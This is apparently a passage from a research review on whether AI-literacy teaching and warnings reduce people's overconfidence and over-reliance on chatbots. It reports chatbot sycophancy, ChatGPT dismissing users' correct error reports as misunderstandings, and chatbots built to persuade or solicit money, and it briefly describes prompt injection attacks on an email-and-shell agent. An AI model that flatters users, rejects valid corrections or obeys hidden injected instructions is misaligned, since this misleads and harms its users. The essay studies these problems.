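Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, looked at what users try for themselves. They searched a ChatGPT forum on Reddit for words related to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. By a rough keyword count, 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. One user reported that after several weeks of adjustments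 the flattery had dropped to a tolerable level and ChatGPT now argued back, sometimes quite hard. Such reports show that prompting can change a chatbot's manner, but they come from people motivated enough to spend weeks on it, and they don't measure whether those people became better calibrated.

Even a skilled prompt cannot supply a fact the model lacks. If Paul asks for the evidence on Monica's car, he may learn that there is none, or he may get a more convincing case for the Fiat. Asking for sources helps only if he opens them, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited one for the wrong Toyota. When some of the Reddit users pointed out an error, ChatGPT replied that they had misunderstood. Unlike Paul, one user knew that something was wrong, but got ChatGPT to admit a mistake only after having Gemini check the exchange.

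If an instruction reliably makes a chatbot more candid, its developer can build it in once for everyone, while teachers would have to pass it on to each user and hope that they remember it. One of the Reddit users would accept flattery as the default if most people prefer it, but wanted the company to disclose it and offer a visible way to choose something else.

The limits of user skill are clearer with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. *Agentic Literacy Debt* (2026) describes prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, on people who used OpenClaw, an agent with access to email, calendars and the computer's command line. The victims had done nothing wrong by the standards of current AI literacy, and no public curriculum teaches people to watch for such attacks. This is a security problem rather than a case of overconfidence. But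 lessons in checking an AI's answers assume that the user sees an answer before anything happens, and agents often act before the user sees one.

### Whether education takes pressure off the companies

Education could even do harm if it made people less inclined to demand better products. Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, make this case about public policy in general. As behavioural scientists, they spent about two decades looking for ways to help individuals save more, eat better and waste less energy, but came to think this was a mistake. They call that approach the i-frame, for "individual". The s-frame, for "system", looks at the rules, norms and institutions within which individuals act. A course for Paul belongs to the i-frame, and a law requiring chatbots to show their uncertainty to the s-frame. A developer's voluntary change fits neither very well,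 since it alters Paul's surroundings without altering any rule.

Part of their complaint is that measures aimed at individuals achieve little. They cite an analysis of 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large American "nudge units", which test small changes in how choices and information are presented to the public. The average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% for nudges reported in academic journals, and selective publication explained about 70% of the difference. Nudges are different from lessons, so the 1.4% figure doesn't show how much a course could achieve, but the gap between the two figures is a good reason to be wary of early published successes in AI teaching.

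Their more serious complaint is that such measures reduce support for stronger ones. In experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, hearing about a nudge towards green energy made people less willing to support a carbon tax, and support rose again once they learned how little the nudge would achieve. Chater and Loewenstein argue that companies have long used this effect by promoting individual responsibility in public while lobbying against regulation. Their book *It's on You* (2026) includes misinformation among the problems this tactic has prolonged, according to *Why Fixing Systems Matters More Than Fixing People*, a seminar report from CHIBE, a behavioural-economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

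*AI Literacy* (2026), a paper on the politics of such teaching, makes a similar criticism of AI-literacy frameworks. It examines four, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD, and finds that all four treat the learner as a careful user of AI output rather than someone with a say in how AI systems are made. The paper also claims that the institutions behind such curricula are typically the ones that create AI systems. Its own examples don't support this, since none of these bodies depends on chatbots for its income. Public bodies can still put too much of the burden on users, but they have less to gain from doing so than a developer would.

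It is uncertain whether AI-literacy teaching weakens support for regulating AI. The evidence on crowding out comes mainly from energy and the environment, and a meta-analysis that Chater and Loewenstein cite found a small negative effect on policy support. Researchers could easily adapt the carbon-tax experiment to test this by telling half of a sample about a planned AI course, then asking everyone whether chatbots should have to show how uncertain their answers are.

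Their critique exposes a gap in the argument for education even if crowding out is negligible. Premise 2 is about what developers will do voluntarily. Chater and Loewenstein are just as pessimistic about companies, but in their reply to critics, *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023), they conclude that people should build political coalitions to change the rules. The argument for education therefore also needs the premise that governments will not compel companies to act, or not soon enough.

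Hertwig (2023), in *The real cause of our complicity*, one of the published replies, gives reasons for adding education. Regulation lags behind technology, digital platforms can change their algorithms overnight, and some mandates are not politically feasible, so people need skills in the meantime. Hertwig also observes that compulsory schooling is itself a systemic measure, perhaps the most successful of its kind. On that view, an AI course in every school would change the system, although it would leave the chatbots as they are.

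Kristal and Davidai (2023), in *The "hearts-and-minds frame"*, are more critical of education than Chater and Loewenstein were. They think measures aimed at individuals can work well when they change behaviour directly, but mostly fail when they try to change it through knowledge and attitudes. In one trial, discouraging patients from taking antibiotics needlessly had no effect, while showing doctors how their prescribing compared with their peers' cut prescriptions by more than 76,000 in six months. A meta-analysis of 201 studies found that financial education had a negligible effect on financial behaviour, yet almost half of US states require some in high school.

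The financial result is the most worrying precedent for premise 3. The comparison isn't exact, because a lesson on saving has to influence decisions made years later, while Paul could practise rating his confidence on the same kind of question he will ask. But he too would have to remember to do it at home, without a teacher. In their reply, Chater and Loewenstein are also doubtful about education aimed at particular behaviours, but they value education in general because an educated public is more likely to vote for wise policies.

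Other critics reject Chater and Loewenstein's division between individual and systemic measures. Hallsworth (2023), in *Behavioral public policy in practice*, calls the distinction incoherent and says that practitioners already work on systemic solutions. Thaler (2023), in *Nudging is being framed*, objects that research on retirement savings, one of Chater and Loewenstein's main examples, has always been about the system. Zhao and Chen (2023) argue that measures aimed at individuals can increase support for systemic reform, and that reform can fail without them. If this holds for AI, people who understand why chatbots guess might be the first to demand ones that don't. The opposite prediction is equally plausible, and the same experiment would test both.

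### Education as one part of the remedy

Many of these writers conclude that education is needed but will not be enough. *I know very well, but all the same…* grants that knowledge is necessary. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), on people who turn to language models for personal advice, argues that design and law cannot solve the problem alone, so people also have to learn to compare the advice with primary sources and other people's views. Islam (2026), in *The Illusion of Friendship*, calls education "a foundational defence" and adds human accountability and designs that make chatbots seem less like people. Noshin and Sultana want users, developers and policymakers to act together. Kristal and Davidai recommend combining policies that reinforce one another. Even Chater and Loewenstein accept that the two kinds of measure can be combined, as they were against smoking.

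This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because those who write about AI are mostly concerned with attachment and flattery, and the others with public policy in general. It may also be too strong to call education "necessary" for preventing overconfidence. If the chatbot had declined Paul's question, he would have kept his doubts even without a lesson in AI literacy. He would need a lesson if the chatbot kept guessing, or if it gave the Fiat as its answer, with a 20% chance of being right, and he had to decide whether to write it down.

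## What AI literacy tests measure, and whether literate people judge themselves better

If lessons about AI make people better judges of their own answers, people who know a lot about AI should overrate themselves less than people who know little. Fernandes and colleagues tested this in their study of logic problems and found a weak tendency for people with higher AI literacy to overrate themselves more. But the result is hard to interpret because they measured AI literacy by asking people to rate their own.

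### What counts as AI literacy

Long and Magerko (2020), in *What is AI Literacy?*, define AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and work with it, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. The competencies do not include programming. Their review of 150 documents produced five themes, each phrased as a question: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it, and how people perceive it.

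Later frameworks divide AI literacy differently, but their components largely overlap. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) describes two. Ng and colleagues (2021) list knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating, and ethics. Allen and Kendeou (2024) list knowledge, evaluation, collaboration, contextualization, autonomy and ethics. Knowledge, evaluation and ethics are on both lists, and Allen and Kendeou's "collaboration" covers much of what Ng and colleagues call use.

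Judging one's own knowledge is on neither list. *Generative AI Literacy* (Zhang and Magerko, 2025) comes closer, with 12 guidelines written with chatbots in mind. The first is to decide whether to use AI for a task. It draws on a UNESCO flow chart that rates ChatGPT as unsafe when accuracy matters and the user can't verify the output. To follow the chart, Paul would have to judge whether he could recognise a wrong answer about Monica's car, which requires knowing something about himself as well as about AI.

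### Asking people what they know, or testing them

Many researchers measure AI literacy with self-report scales, on which people rate their own knowledge and skill. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on AI advisers, used eight such items, each answered from 1 to 7. One was "How familiar are you with limitations and shortcomings of generative AI?" The 121 participants rated themselves fairly high, with an average of 5.2. That average excludes an item on which 15 people agreed that they are *never* alert to privacy and security problems. Some of them probably missed the word "never", a common problem with negatively worded items.

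The alternative to self-ratings is a test with right answers, such as the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test by Jin and colleagues. According to Zhang and Magerko, it covers the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. A question on this topic might describe a chatbot that no longer follows an instruction from the start of a very long conversation, and offer four explanations. People who only think they understand chatbots could give themselves a 7 for familiarity and still choose the wrong one. Tests like this need frequent revision because developers keep extending context windows and the right answers change.

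A self-report scale of AI literacy may partly measure confidence. Someone who rates themselves highly on most things will claim both to know AI's limitations and to have scored well on a logic quiz. The two ratings will then correlate, even if knowing about AI has no effect on how people judge their scores.

Self-report scales can also count heavy use as literacy. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* included an item on how often people used products such as ChatGPT, so frequent users scored as more literate. Hossain found a similar problem in questionnaires about what students gain from AI. Among 382 undergraduates, the most deliberate and critical users scored lowest on every outcome measure, because the items measured only what students had achieved with AI.

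### Twenty logic problems with ChatGPT

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, reports two studies. In Study 1, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT-4o open beside the problems on screen, and had to send it at least one prompt per problem. The researchers compared them with 3,543 people who had answered the same problems without AI for an earlier study and scored 9.5 on average. Study 2 had 452 participants and its own group without AI, and the researchers promised everyone extra pay for estimating their score accurately.

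| Group | Correct out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, ChatGPT (246) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 82 | 77 |
| Study 2, ChatGPT (245) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 86 | 83 |
| Study 2, no AI (207) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 78 | 73 |

ChatGPT raised scores by three to four points, and its users overestimated their scores by about as much. People in Study 2 who worked without it overestimated their scores by a similar amount, and their confidence in individual answers exceeded their accuracy by more than that of ChatGPT users did. They set the confidence slider at about 75 out of 100 on average but got 49% of the problems right, a gap of more than 25 points. People with ChatGPT averaged about 85 and got 67% right, a gap of 18. The slider ran from "unsure" to "certain", so its values are only roughly probabilities. Still, these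 figures give no reason to think that ChatGPT made people more overconfident on this task, where it was right about two-thirds of the time.

Much of ChatGPT users' overestimation of their own scores may come from overrating ChatGPT. Participants in Study 1 guessed afterwards that it would have solved nearly 18 of the 20 problems alone. Over 100 runs, it averaged 13.65, slightly more than the participants scored with its help. When describing how they had worked, 59% said they relied on it heavily. Anyone who copies most of an AI's answers and thinks it gets 18 right will expect a score close to 18.

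### The Dunning-Kruger pattern

In the Dunning-Kruger effect, the people who do worst at a task overrate themselves most, while the best performers often underrate themselves. Fernandes and colleagues looked for it with a statistical model in which each person has a skill level θ:

expected share correct = Φ(θ)

expected share they think is correct = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion, the reverse of the z used for d′. The bias b raises everyone's estimate. Noise σ above 1 pulls estimates towards the middle, so they depend less on skill.

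For the 3,543 people without AI, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78, compared with 0.45 and 1.01 for the ChatGPT users in Study 1. Suppose one person's skill would earn 6.2 points out of 20 and another's would earn 13.8. With the values for people without AI, they would estimate their scores at 8.8 and 13.2, so the weaker person would overrate themselves and the stronger one would slightly underrate themselves. With the values for ChatGPT users, they would estimate 9.6 and 16.5, both about three points too high. In Study 2, σ was also lower with AI (1.13) than without it (1.53).

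The effect disappeared only in this model. In the raw data from Study 1, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. In the model, that difference comes from the shared bias, chance, and the limit on how far high scorers can overestimate, since someone with 16 right answers can overestimate by at most four. The effect's disappearance also does not mean that weak performers became better at judging themselves. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have made people about equally skilled and equally unaware of how they were doing.

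### Self-rated literacy and overestimation

Participants who used ChatGPT also filled in SNAIL, the "Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy", which has 31 self-report items on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. The table gives the correlations for Study 1 and then Study 2. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. AUC measures how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

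| SNAIL subscale | Overestimate of score | Actual score | Average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21, 0.20 | −0.06, −0.04 | 0.13, 0.21 | −0.10, −0.21 |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10, 0.14 | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.25, 0.14 | 0.03, −0.12 |
| Practical application | 0.05, 0.09 | 0.06, 0.12 | 0.24, 0.22 | 0.05, −0.15 |

People who rated their AI literacy higher were more confident but did not reliably score better. Only self-rated technical understanding was reliably linked to overestimation in both studies, and the link was weak. In Study 1, someone whose rating was higher than those of five out of six participants would, on average, have overestimated their score by less than one question more than a typical participant. In Study 2, people who rated their technical understanding highly were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

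The Aalto University press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes the result as a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect. It quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But the Dunning-Kruger effect is about skill at the task, and self-rated literacy was almost unrelated to scores. "Brings" also implies that literacy causes overconfidence, which a correlation can't establish, and neither study gave participants lessons in AI literacy.

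Overestimation may instead have raised self-rated literacy. Participants filled in SNAIL after estimating their scores, so those who believed they had just done very well with ChatGPT may have rated their AI skills higher. Alternatively, general self-confidence may have raised both the score estimates and the literacy ratings. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with little knowledge may overrate their literacy. They could have tested for the effect of self-confidence by giving SNAIL to the group without AI. Knowing about AI doesn't help people who aren't using it, so if self-rated literacy had correlated with overestimation in that group too, general self-confidence would have been the more likely explanation.

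A general habit of overrating oneself should arguably have affected all three subscales equally, and it didn't. But participants rated their technical understanding much lower than the other two areas, at 3.8 on average compared with 5.0 for each of the others. Few laypeople have grounds for a high technical rating, so those who give themselves one may be the most prone to overrate themselves. Technical knowledge could still make people overconfident, for instance by making them feel in control of the tool. To find out, researchers have to assign people to lessons at random and compare their estimated scores with their actual ones.

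### Programmers and bad advice

*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. In an online programming experiment, AI-literate participants took less advice from an AI, especially when the advice was bad. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) similarly found that clinicians who said they were unfamiliar with AI were seven times as likely to make treatment decisions that matched an AI's recommendations.

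The journal BISE accepted the experiment's protocol, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, before data collection, as BISE's *Registered Reports* records, so the researchers could not fit their hypotheses to the results. The protocol called for at least 550 Americans with programming skills. Each participant would write a short piece of Python code, see the coding assistant GitHub Copilot's code for the same task, and have a chance to revise their own. They would then learn what share of hidden tests each version had passed. One group would get bad advice on the second of three tasks. In the protocol's example, the task is to delete incomplete rows from a table, and Copilot, which has no access to the data file, makes up some column names.

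The prediction in the protocol was that literate people would reject more of the bad advice and then take relatively more of the good advice on the next task. But the literate participants were also cautious about good advice, and Leffrang and colleagues write of both "beneficial and detrimental mistrust". The literate participants seem to have been both better at telling good advice from bad and more suspicious in general.

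This result is compatible with the one on logic problems, because spotting bad advice and judging one's own score are different skills. Suppose ChatGPT gets 14 of 20 problems right. Anna catches one of its six errors, scores 15 and guesses 17. Ben catches three, scores 17 and guesses 20. Ben is better at spotting bad advice, but he overestimates his score by three points and Anna overestimates hers by two.

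Knowledge of AI could also help more with the programming task than with the logic task. A programmer who knows that Copilot guesses at details missing from its input has a reason to check its column names against the data. Knowing how ChatGPT works doesn't reveal which step of a legal argument is faulty, and participants in the logic studies who rated their AI literacy higher did not reliably score better. The two teams also used different literacy scales, so "literate" may not mean the same thing in their results. The Paderborn protocol had participants rate their certainty after each task. The researchers planned to use these ratings only as a control, but the ratings could also show whether literate programmers were surest when their code worked.

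### What a course would have to teach

To estimate their scores well, people need to know how often the AI is right on the kind of problem in front of them. A participant in Study 1 who knew ChatGPT's average would have guessed about 14, one point above the average participant's actual score of 13. A course can't simply teach such figures, because they go out of date. Newer models would probably solve nearly all 20 problems, so even the participants' guess of 17 would be too low. A more lasting lesson would be to test an AI on a few questions with known answers before relying on it for similar ones.

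Students would still not know which answers are wrong. Participants' confidence in Study 1 was a poor guide to which answers needed checking, with an average AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. To improve on this, students would have to practise on one question at a time by working out their own answer, reading the AI's, stating how sure they are and then finding out which answer was right.

Asking people to try harder may achieve little, since participants in Study 2 overestimated by nearly four points despite the promise of extra pay for accuracy. Feedback does not always work either. In *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf ran four experiments on people's predictions of how well they would remember studied material, and neither of the two kinds of feedback they tried was effective. Predicting one's memory differs from judging an answer given with AI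 help, so an AI-literacy course would need its own trial.

The trial would also need a suitable measure. Students' SNAIL scores would rise after the course even if they had only come to feel more knowledgeable. A better measure would be to have students predict their scores on problems they solve with AI, before and after the course, and check whether their predictions become more accurate.

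## What warnings and single lessons change

A page of text about ChatGPT is among the easiest AI-literacy lessons to deliver, since a teacher can hand it out and a developer can show it to every new user. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested one on 36 final-year students at Estonian secondary schools. Nineteen students spent about four minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, described its main limitations with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave tips for using it well. The other 17 read only the introduction, which described what ChatGPT is and what it is good at.

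All the students then attempted eight maths puzzles from a competition for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and four of the eight solutions were wrong. Students could either accept ChatGPT's answer or choose from four other options. Overall, they accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Response bias c |
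|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only (17) | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Full lesson (19) | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

Students who read the full lesson accepted fewer wrong answers, but the difference of 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance. They also accepted fewer right answers, a statistically reliable difference of 18 percentage points.

The lesson made students more suspicious, as the rise in c shows, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For students who read only the introduction, d′ is z(0.809) − z(0.559), which is 0.874 − 0.148, or about 0.73. For those who read the full lesson, it is 0.336 − (−0.033), or about 0.37. The lesson may even have made students worse at telling the answers apart, but these values come from group averages over four puzzles of each kind, so the fall in d′ could be chance. On average, students without the lesson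 correctly accepted or rejected 5.0 of the eight answers, and students with it 4.6.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply put students off ChatGPT, because students would then have accepted fewer wrong answers too. But students did accept slightly fewer. If their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) had stayed at 0.73 while their acceptance of right answers fell to 63%, their acceptance of wrong answers would have fallen to about 35%. The experiment was too small to rule out a drop of that size.

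The way the experiment counted rejections may also have exaggerated the harm. A student who solved a puzzle alone and got the same correct answer as ChatGPT could truthfully say they weren't using ChatGPT's answer, but the experiment counted this as rejecting good advice. The student couldn't then pick the right answer from the four options, because Puppart and Aru had removed whatever ChatGPT suggested. If the lesson encouraged students to work alone, some of the apparent under-reliance was students solving puzzles correctly themselves. However, students who had read the lesson took no longer to decide than the others, so there is little sign that they did more of the maths themselves.

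Students who rejected a wrong answer didn't often find the right one. Across both groups, students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times and then chose the correct answer 22 times, or 32%. Guessing among four options would have given 25%. One puzzle involved a man who thinks his clock is five minutes fast and believes the time is 12:00. His clock must show 12:05, but ChatGPT put it at 11:55 and so reached a wrong answer. Half of the students accepted that answer, and only one of the 18 who rejected it solved the puzzle. Knowing that a language model predicts text doesn't teach a student how to solve such a puzzle.

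### Warnings that a diagnostic AI makes errors

Warnings may help people more when they can easily see the right answer for themselves. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments on a task of this kind. Participants played doctors looking for an invented disease in pictures of tissue. Each picture mixed dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. An AI's recommendation appeared above each of the first 60 pictures. It was correct for 50 of these and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

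In Experiment 1, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. Experiment 2, with 198 online participants, replaced the figures with a general warning that AI can reduce human error but is not infallible and can be biased. Experiment 3 repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but had no help from the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of picture on which the AI was wrong.

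| Experiment | Message | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never any AI | 4% | 6% |

The results of Experiments 1 and 2 look encouraging, because warned participants repeated fewer of the AI's errors and still followed its good advice. In all three experiments, people who had the AI's help misclassified at most about 10% of any kind of picture that the AI got right, whether or not they had read a warning. This differs from the result with the Estonian students, probably because suspicion does little harm when checking is easy. A suspicious participant looks at the cells, sees that the AI is right and agrees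 with it.

But the same general warning that worked in Experiment 2 failed in Experiment 3. While the AI was on, warned participants made nearly as many errors as unwarned ones. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped after the AI was off, because only unwarned participants then did reliably worse than people who had never had its help. But testing the warning requires comparing warned participants with unwarned ones, and the difference between their error rates, 15% and 24%, was not reliable.

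Vicente and Matute also recommend telling users an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. In Experiment 1, people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read "80% correct", but this difference could also be due to chance. The only reliable difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the pictures with AI advice.

Participants' estimates suggest that knowing an AI's error rate does not protect people from following its wrong advice. The AI in Experiment 1 was wrong 16.7% of the time. People who had read nothing about its accuracy estimated 22%, while those who had read that it was 80% correct estimated 35%. The first group's estimate was the closest of the three groups, yet they followed the AI's wrong advice most often. In Experiment 3, more than four in five participants with AI help reported noticing errors,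 with or without the warning. Like Jones and colleagues' students, they knew that the AI made mistakes and still made many of the same ones.

### Warnings about persuasion

The clearest success for a short warning was against political persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans rate their views, talk with a chatbot instructed to change those views, and then rate them again. In Study 1, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy. In Study 2, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. The chatbot always took the opposite side from the participant, unless the participant's view was near the middle of the scale.

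Before the conversation, some participants read a warning, about 50 words long, that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In Study 2, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would argue. Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand found that the warnings cut the change in people's views by 48.1%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Learning the direction of the argument made no detectable difference beyond the general warning.

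Without a warning, participants' views moved only about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The warnings reduced this by about 2 points on average, and by less in Study 1 than in Study 2. Some of the movement probably had nothing to do with the chatbot, since people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one when asked again. If so, the warnings removed more than 48% of the chatbot's real influence. The warnings' effect could also be overstated, because people who have just read about manipulation may not like to admit that a chatbot changed their mind. Study 1 partly guarded against this by including a decision about which of two charities should receive a donation.

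The warning did not reliably lower people's trust in generative AI. Trust fell by less than one point out of 100 on average, and the data rule out a fall of much more than two. Orchinik and Rand infer that the protection was specific to political persuasion. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that people became better at telling sound arguments from misleading ones. The studies did not measure whether the chatbot's arguments were sound, so they counted a participant who ignored a good argument as just as well protected as one who ignored a misleading one. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings also weaken persuasion that benefits people.

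*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) suggests that telling people a chatbot is there to persuade them reduces its influence more than telling them it is an AI. When participants learned only that they were talking to an AI, their attitudes shifted by about 13 points, the same as without any disclosure. Among those who learned that the chatbot was there to persuade them, attitudes shifted by 6.3 points. These participants argued back more in their own minds and were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them. They also rated the chatbot as colder and the conversation as more manipulative, which gives anyone running a campaign by chatbot a reason not to disclose its purpose.

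### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a more ambitious lesson, a game of about 15 minutes called LLMimic. The player plays the part of a language model in training, first predicting the next word in a sentence, then answering questions by imitating examples, and finally trying to pick which of two acceptable replies a scoring system prefers. The player's score rises or falls with each choice, and short explanations introduce ideas such as hallucination, when a model makes up facts.

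Of 274 American participants, 141 played the game and 133 watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each then chatted with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means without offering a cause, and one recommended hotels while promoting certain ones as "featured". No real money changed hands, but participants were told to act as if it did.

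Players had 42% lower odds than the comparison group of doing what the chatbot wanted. Odds are the number of people who gave in divided by the number who didn't, so this doesn't mean that 42% fewer people gave in. In the comparison group, 32.4% of people whose chatbot asked for money without a cause agreed to pay. If the average effect applied to that chatbot, the figure would fall by a third, to about 22%. The effect was barely statistically significant, and the true reduction in odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

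Players gave in less often than non-players to all three chatbots, including the one collecting for Save the Children. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this fairly indiscriminate resistance as a possible limitation, but they also see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, players on average promised more to the charity than non-players did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61). These averages are weak evidence, though, because they leave out everyone who refused and come from small groups.

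It is also unclear whether understanding how models are trained made the difference. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the comparison group did, but once Fan and colleagues controlled for who had played, people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. This fits the doubts about self-report scales. The game also taught players directly about persuasion. In the role of the model, they wrote persuasive messages about losing weight and saw how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details. The game therefore included a warning about the threat they were about to face. Testing a version without that material would show whether the lessons on training have any effect by themselves.

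### Prompting against sycophancy

All these lessons aim to change how people respond to an AI's output. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tried to improve the output itself by teaching people to ask better questions. Their 60 participants, who averaged about 50 years old and had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by their usefulness for survival in an imagined emergency. In each task, they made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. They did two tasks before the training and two after.

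All 60 participants watched a short video on AI literacy that warned about sycophancy. Then 28 of them learned general techniques for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for a chatbot that merely agrees with them, leave their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence.

Training users against sycophancy made GPT-4o less likely to repeat a user's mistake at exactly the same place in the ranking. The odds fell by about three-quarters compared with the group that had learned general prompting. But the chatbot was still just as likely to include users' mistaken items somewhere in its advice, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. Some of the improvement might also have happened without the training. The sycophancy-training group started out with much more agreement on a related measure, how closely the chatbot followed the order of a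 user's mistaken items, so some decline was likely anyway.

The likely problem is that users had already told the chatbot their rankings. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o repeats items because they are prominent in the conversation, which can happen even without sycophancy. On average, a participant's first ranking contained about two items that experts would have left out of their top six, and the more such items a user started with, the more appeared in the chatbot's advice. Users can avoid this by asking for the chatbot's ranking before revealing their own. But those who most need correcting don't know which of their items are mistaken, so they can't remove just those. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that training users may not be enough and that the systems need to change too.

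Everyone in the experiment watched the common video, so its effect couldn't be measured. With 60 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy. It does show that a lesson can change how a chatbot responds without improving the user's decisions.

### Why some warnings work better than others

The most obvious difference between the lessons and warnings that worked and those that failed is whether they taught people about the specific threat they faced or about AI in general. The Estonian students learned how ChatGPT works and that it sometimes makes things up, but not which of the eight answers to distrust. Orchinik and Rand's participants learned that a chatbot may argue one side of a case, and then talked to one that did. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* provides the best evidence that this difference matters, because its two disclosures were the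 only difference between the conversations. However, a warning doesn't need every detail, since naming the chatbot's position had no measurable effect beyond that of the general warning about persuasion.

For factual advice, a comparable warning would identify the kinds of question a model gets wrong. Puppart and Aru mention two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. Chiang and Yin (2021) had people read that a model performs worse on data unlike its training data, which indicates when to be careful. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. General instruction can therefore sometimes help, and the difference between the two kinds of lesson is probably one of degree. None of these studies compared a general lesson with a specific warning on the same factual task.

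The test for warnings about persuasion is also easier. When a chatbot always tries to change people's minds and the warning is meant to reduce that change, any increase in suspicion counts as success. Suspicion hurt the Estonian students because half of ChatGPT's answers were right. If half of the political chatbots had been correcting factual errors, the same warning might have done harm in those conversations. A 48.1% reduction in attitude change therefore can't be compared with a change in d′, and it gives no reason to expect a similar warning to halve over-reliance on factual advice.

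People who resist persuasion also often have a view of their own to keep, as when a voter doubts a chatbot's case against the minimum wage. Paul had no earlier view about Monica's car, and a student who can't solve a puzzle has no answer of their own. In Vicente and Matute's task, participants could look at the cells on the screen and judge for themselves. Warnings may work best when people already have an answer or can easily find one, and so protect them least on the questions they most often take to a chatbot.

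Research on misinformation also suggests that learning to spot tricks does not always help people judge what is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that detect manipulation in chats, reviews studies of psychological inoculation, which shows people weakened examples of manipulation so that they will recognise it later. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people found that inoculation made them better at telling reliable from unreliable material without making them distrust everything. But in five other studies with 7,286 people, inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people recognise the technique and did not help them tell true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this work used posts and headlines. A chatbot may mix sound and misleading advice in a single conversation, and its errors are often not attempts to manipulate,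 as in the example of Paul and Monica's car.

All of these experiments tested people straight away, so timing can't explain why their results differ. The political conversations began right after the warning, and the students solved their puzzles right after reading the text. Vicente and Matute's session took about a quarter of an hour, so at most minutes passed between their warning and any decision. This makes the successes less impressive, since Paul might read a warning in September and ask about a film in December. Fan and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time.

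A developer could prevent forgetting by showing a warning in every conversation, but people may stop reading it. *AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people were more likely to disregard a security-style warning that interrupted a task than one that appeared at a quieter moment. Permanent warnings can also be wrong for the system they accompany. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less willing to trust a fair model.

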